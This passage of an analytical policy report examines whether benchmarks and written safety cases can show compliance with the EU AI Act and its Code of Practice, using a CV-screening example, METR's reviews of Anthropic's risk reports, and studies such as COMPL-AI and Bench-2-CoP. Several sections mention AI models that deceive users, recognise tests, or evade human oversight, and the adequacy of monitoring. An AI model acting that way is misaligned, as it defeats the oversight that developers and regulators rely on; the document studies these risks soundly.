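The chapter gives light-weight benchmarks more influence in one place. If a developer can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, it can skip some of these duties. A typical case might be a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the developer has already assessed. Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, the new model qualifies with regard to a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

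- After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

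A lower score counts in the model's favour here because a less capable model can usually do less harm. But a new model could be no better at hacking than the old one but more inclined to deceive its users, and a capability benchmark wouldn't detect the difference. The developer would have to notice it under the third condition.

The older model must also qualify as a "safe reference model". To qualify, it must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or the developer must have completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The developer must know the older model well, including its design and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. If the developer lacks information or its measurements may be wrong, it must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin. If the older model later loses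 its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

A developer that meets all these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give them free access to the model afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the new model is similarly safe on every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates aren't required either. The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report, with a justification of how both models meet the criteria.

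So even here, benchmark scores don't show on their own that a risk is acceptable. They help to show that the new model is no worse than the old one, which somebody must already have judged acceptable by other means. For models from before July 2025, that judgement may have little support, because they can qualify without a full assessment under the Code. Small increases could also add up. If each new model scores one point higher than the last and becomes the reference for the next, the tenth new model is ten points above the original, without anyone having compared the two. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for a comparison with the oldest model in the chain.

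A developer might also be tempted to choose benchmarks on which its new model does badly. Recital (i) of the Code provides a general safeguard against such tactics by requiring anyone applying a measure to read it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A developer that ran a state-of-the-art benchmark with little bearing on the risk could hardly say that it had served that purpose. This requirement makes the Code harder to game, but it also makes compliance harder to check automatically, because software can more easily confirm that a developer ran a test than that the test served its purpose.

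Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act either. According to the European Commission, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. But under the Code's first objective, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory therefore has an accepted way to make its case, but the AI Office can still reject that case. This is much weaker protection than O'Keefe and Frazier's strongest suggested option, conclusive evidence of reasonable care.

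### How a safety case uses a test result

The justification in a Model Report is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The writer starts with that conclusion and breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it. Each claim needs its own evidence. A test result supports one of these claims, and the writer uses the rest of the argument to explain why that claim matters.

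The CV company could write one about its shortlisting ratio. Suppose the conclusion is that, when recruiters use the software as instructed to fill office jobs, the remaining risk of unfairly rejecting women is acceptable. The argument might look like this:

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the test CVs, the software shortlists women at 0.90 times the rate of men or better, with 95% confidence | Automated test on 20,000 CVs from each sex, with a ratio of 0.95 and a lower end of 0.92 |
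| 2 | The test CVs resemble the ones that employers upload | Comparison with a sample of real applications, by occupation, age and career history |
| 3 | Recruiters catch some of the software's mistakes | Logs of how often recruiters open and shortlist CVs that the software ranked low |
| 4 | A ratio of 0.90 is acceptable for this use, and the company can't feasibly narrow the remaining gap | Written reasons, a comparison with shortlists that recruiters made unaided, and a record of the changes the company tried |
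| 5 | The other claims will stay true | Weekly monitoring, and a rule that the company reviews the case whenever it changes the language model |

Suppose an official checks claim 2 and finds that only 2% of the women in the test set have had a long career break, compared with 15% of the women who apply. The software shortlists 8% of women with such a break, 20.2% of other women, and 21% of men. In the test set, it shortlists about 20% of women overall, which gives the ratio of 0.95 on the dashboard. Among real applicants, it shortlists about 18.4% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.87.

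Claim 1 is still true and its light is still green, but claim 2 is false, so the test no longer supports the conclusion. With only the dashboard, the official would have had no particular reason to ask about career breaks, because nothing on it depended on the test CVs resembling real ones. The official can use the safety case to see what to check.

It also shows how much of the work software could do. The evidence for claim 1 comes entirely from an automated test, and software could collect most of the evidence for claims 2, 3 and 5. For claim 4, software could calculate the ratio in shortlists that recruiters made unaided, but the company would still have to argue that doing as well as recruiters is good enough, since the recruiters may be biased too.

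A safety case can leave things out as easily as a test can. This one doesn't cover applicants with disabilities, older applicants, or the effect of hidden text in CVs. The company would need a similar argument for each hazard, and another for the overall risk.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

The AI developer Anthropic published a full-scale argument of this kind in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report belongs to Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy rather than to the Code, but the form is similar. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, is over 60 pages long and makes eight numbered claims.

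The third claim, for instance, is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment without Anthropic's knowledge. Four sub-claims support it, covering Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its assessment of those models' alignment. Tests of the models' behaviour fall mainly under the fourth. Anthropic also lists limitations, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the fourth sub-claim is weaker than it looks, and the argument must rely more on the other three.

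METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

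Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the argument itself. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

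The conclusion was probably true, but its justification was inadequate. People who want a written justification ask for one mainly because of this distinction. A pass for "low risk" would have been correct in July, but it would have hidden that the result depended mostly on what the models couldn't yet do. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, the developer would have to name such an improvement in capabilities as a condition under which its justification no longer holds.

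An earlier review is more favourable to tests. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people answer such surveys unreliably. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including the results of its own evaluations of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. The written argument was poor in this case even though the tests were good, so a justification does not replace measuring the right thing.

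People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Cost, delay and self-interest

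An obvious objection is that few companies could pay for a 60-page argument and an outside review, and the CV company would struggle to pay for either. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that assessing and mitigating systemic risk takes significant time and money. They reply that the detail should be proportionate to the risk, that developers can share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and that smaller companies may submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. The "similarly safe" rule also spares developers some of the work on models that add little risk. The CV company could make its five-claim argument in a few pages, and it would spend most of the money on collecting evidence that it ought to have anyway.

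AI could also write much of the document, as Ohm expects it will for other compliance paperwork. This would save money, but it would remove one benefit of requiring a written justification. An engineer who has to explain in writing why 0.90 is acceptable may discover there is no good reason. If a language model produces a plausible reason in seconds, nobody at the company has to think about it.

Delay is a harder problem. Twenty business days is four working weeks, and Marino and Lane's complaint that people can't keep pace with AI systems applies even more to a written justification than to a manual test. The Code partly addresses this with automated checks between full assessments. A developer also has to start again only after updates that materially undermine its reasons. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the Model Report up to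 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. These rules shorten the wait for the paperwork but not the evaluations, presumably by design.

The most serious objection is that the developer writes its own justification. It chooses the tiers, the margin and the evidence, and it profits if the justification is accepted. A skilled writer can make a weak case sound convincing, whereas a test with a fixed answer key at least limits what the developer can say about the result.

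Outside review is the usual reply. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with an internal review and one by METR. METR's later criticisms suggest that a reviewer can find real faults, even one as small as a single miscounted answer. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

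The commentator SE Gyges doubts that such a reviewer is independent enough, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. The Code would not necessarily exclude METR. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and requires suitable conflict of interest policies, but doesn't mention friendships.

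Gyges wrote before METR's reviews in October and November, whose criticisms are some evidence against the charge. The November one also shows a different limit on outside review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check much of its reasoning, which a written justification is supposed to expose.

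Under the Code, the AI Office can check the reasoning in a Model Report even when the public can't, because it receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. No regulator would read the CV company's safety case before the company started selling. The company could keep it on file until an authority asked to see it, perhaps after the first complaint from a rejected applicant.

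## The case that acceptable risk is a judgement no test can make

When that complaint arrives, the authority, the company and the applicant may accept every number in the file and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The company thinks a shortlisting ratio of 0.95 is good. The applicant replies that for every 20 women the software shortlists, it passes over one more whom it would have shortlisted at the men's rate. Running the test again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because nobody disputes the result.

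People who doubt that tests can show compliance expect this kind of dispute wherever a law uses the word "acceptable". Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A test produces a measurement, such as the ratio of 0.95.
2. To call the remaining risk acceptable, somebody has to weigh harm to some people (women whom the software wrongly rejects) against benefits to others (employers who fill jobs faster, and the company that sells the software).
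3. No measurement determines how much weight each side should get.
4. A pass therefore shows that the risk is acceptable only if somebody with the authority to do so has already decided which results are acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reviews how aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries set limits on risk, and finds no good general guidance on how to do so. Whoever sets a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing the risk should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Engineers can estimate the harm and the cost, but their estimates don't determine how much of one to accept to avoid the other.

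A single score can also hide who bears the harm. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that equally accurate models often make their mistakes on different people. Suppose two ranking models each decide 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, and only 40 of their 100 mistakes are the same. The models then disagree about 120 applicants, whose chances depend on which model the company happens to choose. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest training several comparable models, measuring how much they disagree about each person, and reporting this to the employer so that a recruiter can look at the doubtful cases. That test would be useful, but somebody would still have to decide how many doubtful cases are tolerable.

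Article 9 also requires a judgement on the overall risk, which is harder to make when reducing one hazard increases another. If a change to the ranking model helps women but hurts older applicants, the company needs some way to compare the two effects. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for judging overall risk remain underdeveloped for the most capable models, and few researchers have examined whether methods from older industries would work for them.

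### Why legislators choose vague words

Lawyers argued about this kind of problem long before AI. In the best-known example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". Nobody can deduce the answer to a debatable case from the rule, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

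In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture". Better drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because legislators can't foresee every case and so haven't fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles wanted a peaceful park, but until a child turned up with an electric toy car, they had never considered whether to give up a little peace for the child's pleasure. Whoever decides the case settles what the rule means and makes its aim more definite.

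The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in the park. Anyone would call it a vehicle, but Fuller thought we couldn't know whether the rule covered it without considering what the rule was for. Numerical thresholds are open to the same objection. If the CV software shortlisted people by lottery, it would score almost perfectly on the ratio of women to men, but nobody would think it had treated well-qualified applicants fairly.

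Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to follow and enforce. A rule can be complex, so a fifty-page table of minimum ratios for different occupations would still be one.

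Article 9(5) is a standard, but an automated test can only apply a rule, because the software needs a pass mark before it can report a pass. Somebody therefore has to turn the standard into a rule before the test is relevant to compliance, and the choice between rules and standards is contested. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, argued that disputes over the form of law and over its substance belong to a single conflict, which he traced through 150 years of moral, economic and political argument.

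Legislators have good reasons to start with a standard. The AI Act's high-risk uses range from ranking CVs to assisting judges, and no single number would suit them all. In his chapter on open texture, Hart warned that legislators who insist on a precise rule settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". He described two alternatives. When an industry's circumstances vary too much for uniform rules, the legislature can require a "fair rate" or a "safe system" and let a specialist body work out what that means, perhaps after a hearing. It can also withhold penalties until then. When the circumstances vary but are familiar from everyday life, the law can require "reasonable care" and let people weigh the competing considerations themselves, though they may learn only from a court that they were wrong.

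The EU has used parts of both approaches. Its delay of Article 9 resembles Hart's approach for varied industries, but each provider still makes the first judgement, as drivers do when they decide what reasonable care requires. This second approach seems less suitable for AI, because most people know roughly what careful driving looks like but few know what a careful shortlisting ratio would be.

### Three readings of "risk"

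Applying the Act's definition of risk requires judgement. Article 3 defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable readings, and that the choice between them can change which systems count as high-risk.

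In an example with invented numbers, three companies sell tools to employers, and each tool processes 100,000 applicants a year. The severity points are somebody's estimate of how bad each harm is for the person who suffers it.

| Tool | Harm | Severity | Probability per applicant | Severity × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview scheduler | Offers only times the applicant can't attend | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
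| CV ranker | Rejects a well-qualified applicant | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Background checker | Wrongly reports a criminal conviction | 500 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

The last column gives the expected risk, which is the average harm per applicant. It is highest for the CV ranker and lowest for the background checker. A regulator who looks at severity first would rank the background checker as the riskiest tool and the scheduler as the safest, and one who looks at probability first would do the reverse. A regulator with time to examine only two of the tools would therefore skip the background checker if they went by expected risk or probability, but not if they went by severity.

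The probabilities also depend on what counts as an event. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days or that it will rain for 40% of today. The background checker wrongs one applicant in 10,000, which is about ten people a year. A company could truthfully report either a 0.01% chance of wronging a given applicant or a chance of over 99.99% of wronging at least one applicant in a year.

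Severity is even harder to measure. A loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and a victim, a court and society at large judge the same harm differently. Money is a convenient measure of damage to property but an odd one for damage to free speech or democracy. When the Commission assessed the likely impact of the Act, it concluded that it couldn't quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts sometimes award money for such harms anyway. In one case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, the Commission had to pay €400 to a person whose data had unlawfully ended up outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from low to very high instead, as courts in effect do when they decide that one right outweighs another. This avoids made-up points like those in the table, but a rank such as "very high" can't be multiplied by a probability such as 0.01%.

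The ranking depends heavily on the made-up points. If people who had lost a job over a false criminal record set the scale, they might give that harm 2,500 points instead of 500. The background checker's expected risk would then rise to 0.25, moving it from last place to first without any change to the software.

Gasiola and colleagues think expected risk alone is a poor reading of the Act. It can make a catastrophic but very unlikely harm look minor, and it ignores what a system is for. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, for instance, but allows it for medical or safety reasons. They read "combination" as a balancing exercise. It starts with the expected risk of the unregulated system and the benefits of its purpose, then factors in how far regulation would reduce the risk and what it would cost companies and regulators. The right category is the least strict one that keeps the balanced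 risk at or below an acceptable level.

They combine this with a severity-first approach, in which the regulator considers how bad the harm would be before considering how probable it is. They find this order in the Act. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, however unlikely the harm in a particular case. For the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the legislators started from the severity of the possible harm, and a provider can then try to show that its system poses no significant risk.

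Putting severity first is a sensible way to protect fundamental rights, but it would leave out the scheduler's harm and every other harm that is minor each time but very common. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly while the total effect is large. A regulator could treat the total as one severe harm, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as a single event.

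These choices allow what they call "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the reading that suits it. Suppose the maker of the background checker runs 5,000 test checks and finds no false convictions. At the true rate of one in 10,000, this would happen about 61% of the time. If the company counts only the harms it has observed, it will estimate the probability, and therefore the risk, at zero. A cautious assessor, working from the same honest test, would use the upper end of the 95% confidence range, about 0.06%, and get an expected risk of 0.30, higher than anything in the table. Under its method, the company would even benefit from testing less, since with only 500 checks it would have a 95% chance of finding no false convictions.

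Gasiola and colleagues worry mainly that providers will use such methods to avoid the high-risk category, but they note that Article 9 also leaves the risk assessment to the provider. They recommend estimating probability under several interpretations. This would make risk hacking harder, because a reader would see both the zero and the 0.30.

They argue that fundamental rights are compatible with quantification and that the Act needs both, because it can't match its rules to the danger without some way of comparing risks. But they also describe the choice of method as political. Their paper therefore supports the claim that measurements don't determine the weighing, but not the view that numbers should be kept out of it.

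### Who may decide

Because the weighing is a choice, it matters who makes it. The fullest discussion is *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, by the Australian-based legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023). It examines the versions of Article 9 that the EU institutions were then negotiating. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible", which seems to avoid any weighing, since a provider would keep reducing risks until it could do no more.

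Fraser and Bello y Villarino looked at how the same phrase had affected the regulation of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers consider the cost of reducing a risk. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants told manufacturers to keep weighing the costs, but in a separate document. Companies still made value judgements, and the strict wording gave them a reason to hide those judgements.

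The two scholars would rather have the weighing done openly, under a test of reasonableness. Courts in negligence cases ask how likely and severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much less useful they would have made the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would save lives, but we don't impose one everywhere because it would make driving much less useful. To keep companies from giving their own costs too much weight, the scholars suggest the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

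The European Parliament wanted Article 9 to require that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text omits "reasonably", though it includes Parliament's phrase "technically feasible". Scholars still use similar ideas to interpret "acceptable". *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, interprets acceptable residual risk using precaution, proportionality and the same "as low as reasonably practicable" principle.

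These principles leave open who should apply them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino distrust providers, who save money whenever they resolve a doubt in their own favour. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. They are nearly as wary of standards bodies, whose members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights. Courts have the legitimacy to weigh rights and interests, but critics doubt that judges can assess the trade-offs in a complex design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote an earlier policy document in which the Commission called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". They conclude that regulators with political legitimacy should make these judgements or at least guide them, and that the people affected should have a real say.

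Consulting the people exposed to a risk wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable either. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability. Job applicants may put up with CV-screening software because every large employer uses it, and a survey could accurately record their acceptance. The company would still have to show that they should have to bear the risk it imposes on them.

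### Would a human assessor do any better?

Nearly everything in this argument applies to people as well as software, since Hart was writing about judges. Neither the dashboard nor an official who reads the CV company's safety case can find the correct ratio, because there isn't one. Two officials might reach opposite conclusions about two similar companies, and neither would have had to announce a limit beforehand. If an authority publishes a threshold in advance, applicants and companies can at least challenge it before the software rejects anyone.

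Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build a certification scheme around this idea. A public authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. Software then tests the system on random variations of its inputs and calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the authority's figure. Levy and Perl compare that figure to a speed limit, through which society accepts a certain number of accidents in return for mobility. They insist that the figure can't come from engineering alone or from the developer. The authority also puts its reasons on the record so that the people affected can contest them.

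The scheme has some large gaps. It measures whether a system copes with disturbances such as glare on a camera lens, but it excludes fairness, so it couldn't test the CV company's most obvious hazard. Levy and Perl also don't say how the authority should choose its figure. In their example, an emergency braking system for cars, they borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. That is fine for an illustration, but a hurried regulator might do the same and skip the public debate the scheme depends on.

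Still, the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks human assessors can find an answer that tests can't. It doesn't refute the four-step argument, because Levy and Perl's certificate depends on an authority having made the judgement first. No authority has made that judgement about the CV company's 0.90, so an official is free to call it too low.

Failing a test can prove more than passing one. Hart noted that even the vaguest standards have extreme cases that everyone can recognise. If the software shortlisted women at a fifth of the rate of equally qualified men, the authority wouldn't need an official threshold to find the risk unacceptable. If it shortlisted them at 95% of the men's rate, the authority couldn't be as sure that the risk was acceptable.

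Unforeseen cases are a problem even for a threshold that a public authority has set after proper debate. Suppose the Commission approved a threshold of 0.90 for women and men, and the software later turned out to mark down CVs written with a dictation program that many applicants with dyslexia use. The Commission would not have weighed those applicants' interests when it chose the threshold, so somebody would have to weigh them now.

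## Can a vague duty be turned into measurable tests?

Somebody has to decide what to measure before anyone can argue about a threshold such as 0.90. Researchers use "operationalisation" to mean turning a legal term into a metric and a threshold. The CV company has to make at least seven choices to get from Article 9 to a single light on its dashboard, and each choice leaves something out.

### From the duty to the test set

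The company first picks a duty, here the requirement in paragraph 5 that the residual risk from each hazard be acceptable. The same paragraph also requires the company to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. A test that compares the software with a fixed limit doesn't cover this second requirement, because it can't show whether the company could have reduced the risks further.

Next, the company names unfair rejection of women as a hazard. It needs separate tests for older applicants, applicants with disabilities, and combinations of groups, since software could treat women and older people fairly on average and still reject too many older women.

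The company also has to decide where in the software to test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes screening in five stages. The software extracts facts from the CV, converts them into lists of numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the applicant, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final decision. If the software fails to extract a job listed on a CV because of an unusual layout, the applicant will get a lower score even if the scoring model is perfectly fair. A test that gives the scoring model already extracted facts would not detect this error.

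The company needs a measurable property to stand in for "unfairly", which no software can measure directly. It chooses to compare how often the software shortlists women and men. It could instead have swapped the names on otherwise identical CVs and checked whether the ranking changed. Software that passes the name-swap test might still penalise career breaks, which would hurt more women than men. Equal shortlisting rates also wouldn't rule out bad treatment of particular women.

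The company's metric is the women's shortlisting rate divided by the men's. This ratio doesn't show the size of the gap between the rates. It is 0.90 if the software shortlists 18% of women and 20% of men, and also if it shortlists 72% of women and 80% of men, but the gap is two percentage points in the first case and eight in the second.

The threshold then reduces the ratio to a pass or a fail. If the threshold is 0.90, the dashboard shows the same green light for a ratio of 0.91 as for 0.99, so it gives the company no reason to close the rest of the gap.

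Finally, the company needs CVs to test on, so it uses old job applications to its existing customers, mostly banks and insurers. The result may not hold for a hospital that hires nurses, or for CVs in a language missing from those applications.

All these choices are reasonable, but so are many others. With just two sensible options at each of the seven steps, the company could have built 128 different tests.

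### Two fairness metrics, opposite verdicts

Some of those tests would contradict each other. Suppose the company tries its software on applications for engineering jobs and gets these invented results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants whom recruiters labelled suitable | 300 | 400 |
| Applicants whom the software shortlists | 240 | 300 |
| Shortlisted applicants with a "suitable" label | 210 | 280 |

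The software shortlists 24% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants, a ratio of 0.80, so the software fails. But the company could reasonably compare only the suitable applicants, since an employer has no duty to interview people who can't do the job. The software shortlists 210 of the 300 suitable women and 280 of the 400 suitable men. That is 70% of each group, a ratio of 1.00, so the software passes. Testing more CVs would reduce the sampling error, but the two comparisons would still give different results.

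People who prefer the ratio among suitable applicants would attribute the overall gap to who applied, while those who prefer the overall ratio would ask how accurate the labels are. Suppose recruiters had wrongly labelled 100 suitable women as unsuitable. There would then be 400 suitable women. The software shortlisted only 240 women in total, so it would have shortlisted at most 60% of the suitable women, compared with 70% of suitable men. The ratio among suitable applicants would be at most 0.86, and the software would fail on both metrics. Better labels could therefore settle part of this disagreement.

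Even if every label is right, the company can't easily make both ratios equal to 1. Suppose it changes the software to shortlist 60 more women, 45 of them suitable. The overall ratio rises to 1.00, but the software now shortlists 85% of suitable women and only 70% of suitable men, which is unfair to the men. To make both ratios equal to 1, all 60 extra women would have to come from those whom recruiters had labelled unsuitable. A threshold of 0.90 allows some inequality, so the software could narrowly pass both tests by shortlisting 30 more women, 20 of them suitable. Article 9 doesn't mention either metric, so the company has to decide whether to use one, the other or both.

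### COMPL-AI's attempt at the whole Act

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) presented the most ambitious early translation of the Act into tests. They tested large language models on their own, not finished products such as the CV software.

COMPL-AI collects the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models and restates each one as a property that AI researchers already study. It sorts these properties under the six ethical principles described in a recital of the Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, and then looks for existing benchmarks to measure them. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness. To test this, COMPL-AI gives a model multiple-choice exam questions, repeats them with spelling mistakes, dialect or different wording, and measures how much the model's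 performance changes.

Some duties keep more of their meaning than others when they are turned into tests. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 questions, some of them misleading, and counts how often the model denies being human. This is close to the duty, but a model that tells the truth when asked doesn't necessarily inform people who don't ask.

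In other cases, a legal concept changes meaning when it becomes a technical requirement. Under Article 7, the Commission considers how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's results when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. COMPL-AI turns this into "corrigibility", a property of AI systems and models. But whether a rejected job applicant can be reconsidered depends mainly on the recruiter. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that corrigibility depends heavily on the rest of the system and has no clear technical definition, and they provide no test for it. They also found no adequate test for explainability. They derived no technical requirements from the principle of human agency and oversight because they read it as a demand on how people use AI systems.

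COMPL-AI doesn't have a separate benchmark for Article 9 either. It uses a summary of the scores for robustness, bias and other properties to cover the duty to estimate and evaluate risks. These scores could help someone judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but COMPL-AI doesn't include that judgement.

According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024), the suite has about 27 benchmarks. Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 of them on 12 models. They couldn't run some benchmarks that required information developers hadn't released, such as training data. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1. GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.82. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern of the scores is still instructive. Every model was weak on fairness, scoring between 0.37 and 0.63. All 12 models got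 full marks for protecting personal data, but only because the test couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them.

Guldimann and colleagues calculated the overall scores as simple averages, weighting the requirements equally because the Act doesn't rank them. As a result, a model's good score for avoiding toxic language can offset a poor score for fairness. Article 9 doesn't allow this, because it requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable, as well as the overall risk.

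Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, although most of it did not yet apply. Their clearest evidence was that developers had disclosed too little about their training data and methods, and that no model came with a watermark to identify its output as machine-made. It is easy to establish that a required document or watermark is missing, but no one had set a passing mark for the other scores. Guldimann and colleagues said that until concrete compliance standards existed, they couldn't use their results to say conclusively whether a model complied.

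### What the popular benchmarks leave out

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction in *Bench-2-CoP*, starting with popular benchmarks and looking for the regulatory concerns these covered. They sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks using the Code of Practice's list of capabilities and propensities. A capability is something a model can do, such as find weaknesses in software, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as discriminate.

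Prandi and colleagues used an LLM judge to sort the questions. To choose the judge, they had experts label 597 of the questions and compared three models' labels with the experts' labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. Only 31 questions dealt with offensive hacking, and 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. These abilities are central to loss of control, one of the four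 risks that every signatory of the Code must consider.

The judge assigned questions to categories too readily, so even the well-covered categories have less coverage than they appear to. It counted most of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement. Most of the roughly 800 questions it classified under misalignment test a model's knowledge of ethical theories. It also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, which is hard to believe. These errors make the zeros more convincing, because even with such a loose standard the judge found no questions that fit those categories.

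The total of 194,955 is also misleading. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, but its actual test has only 14,042. The public download also contains 1,531 validation questions, 285 example questions and 99,842 training questions, which brings the total to exactly 115,700. So about half of the questions that Prandi and colleagues sorted seem to be training material, which developers don't use to measure a model's performance. Removing the training questions would leave any empty category empty. The 61.6% average would stay between about 49% and 66%, whatever share of MMLU's real test questions concern hallucination, because each benchmark has equal weight.

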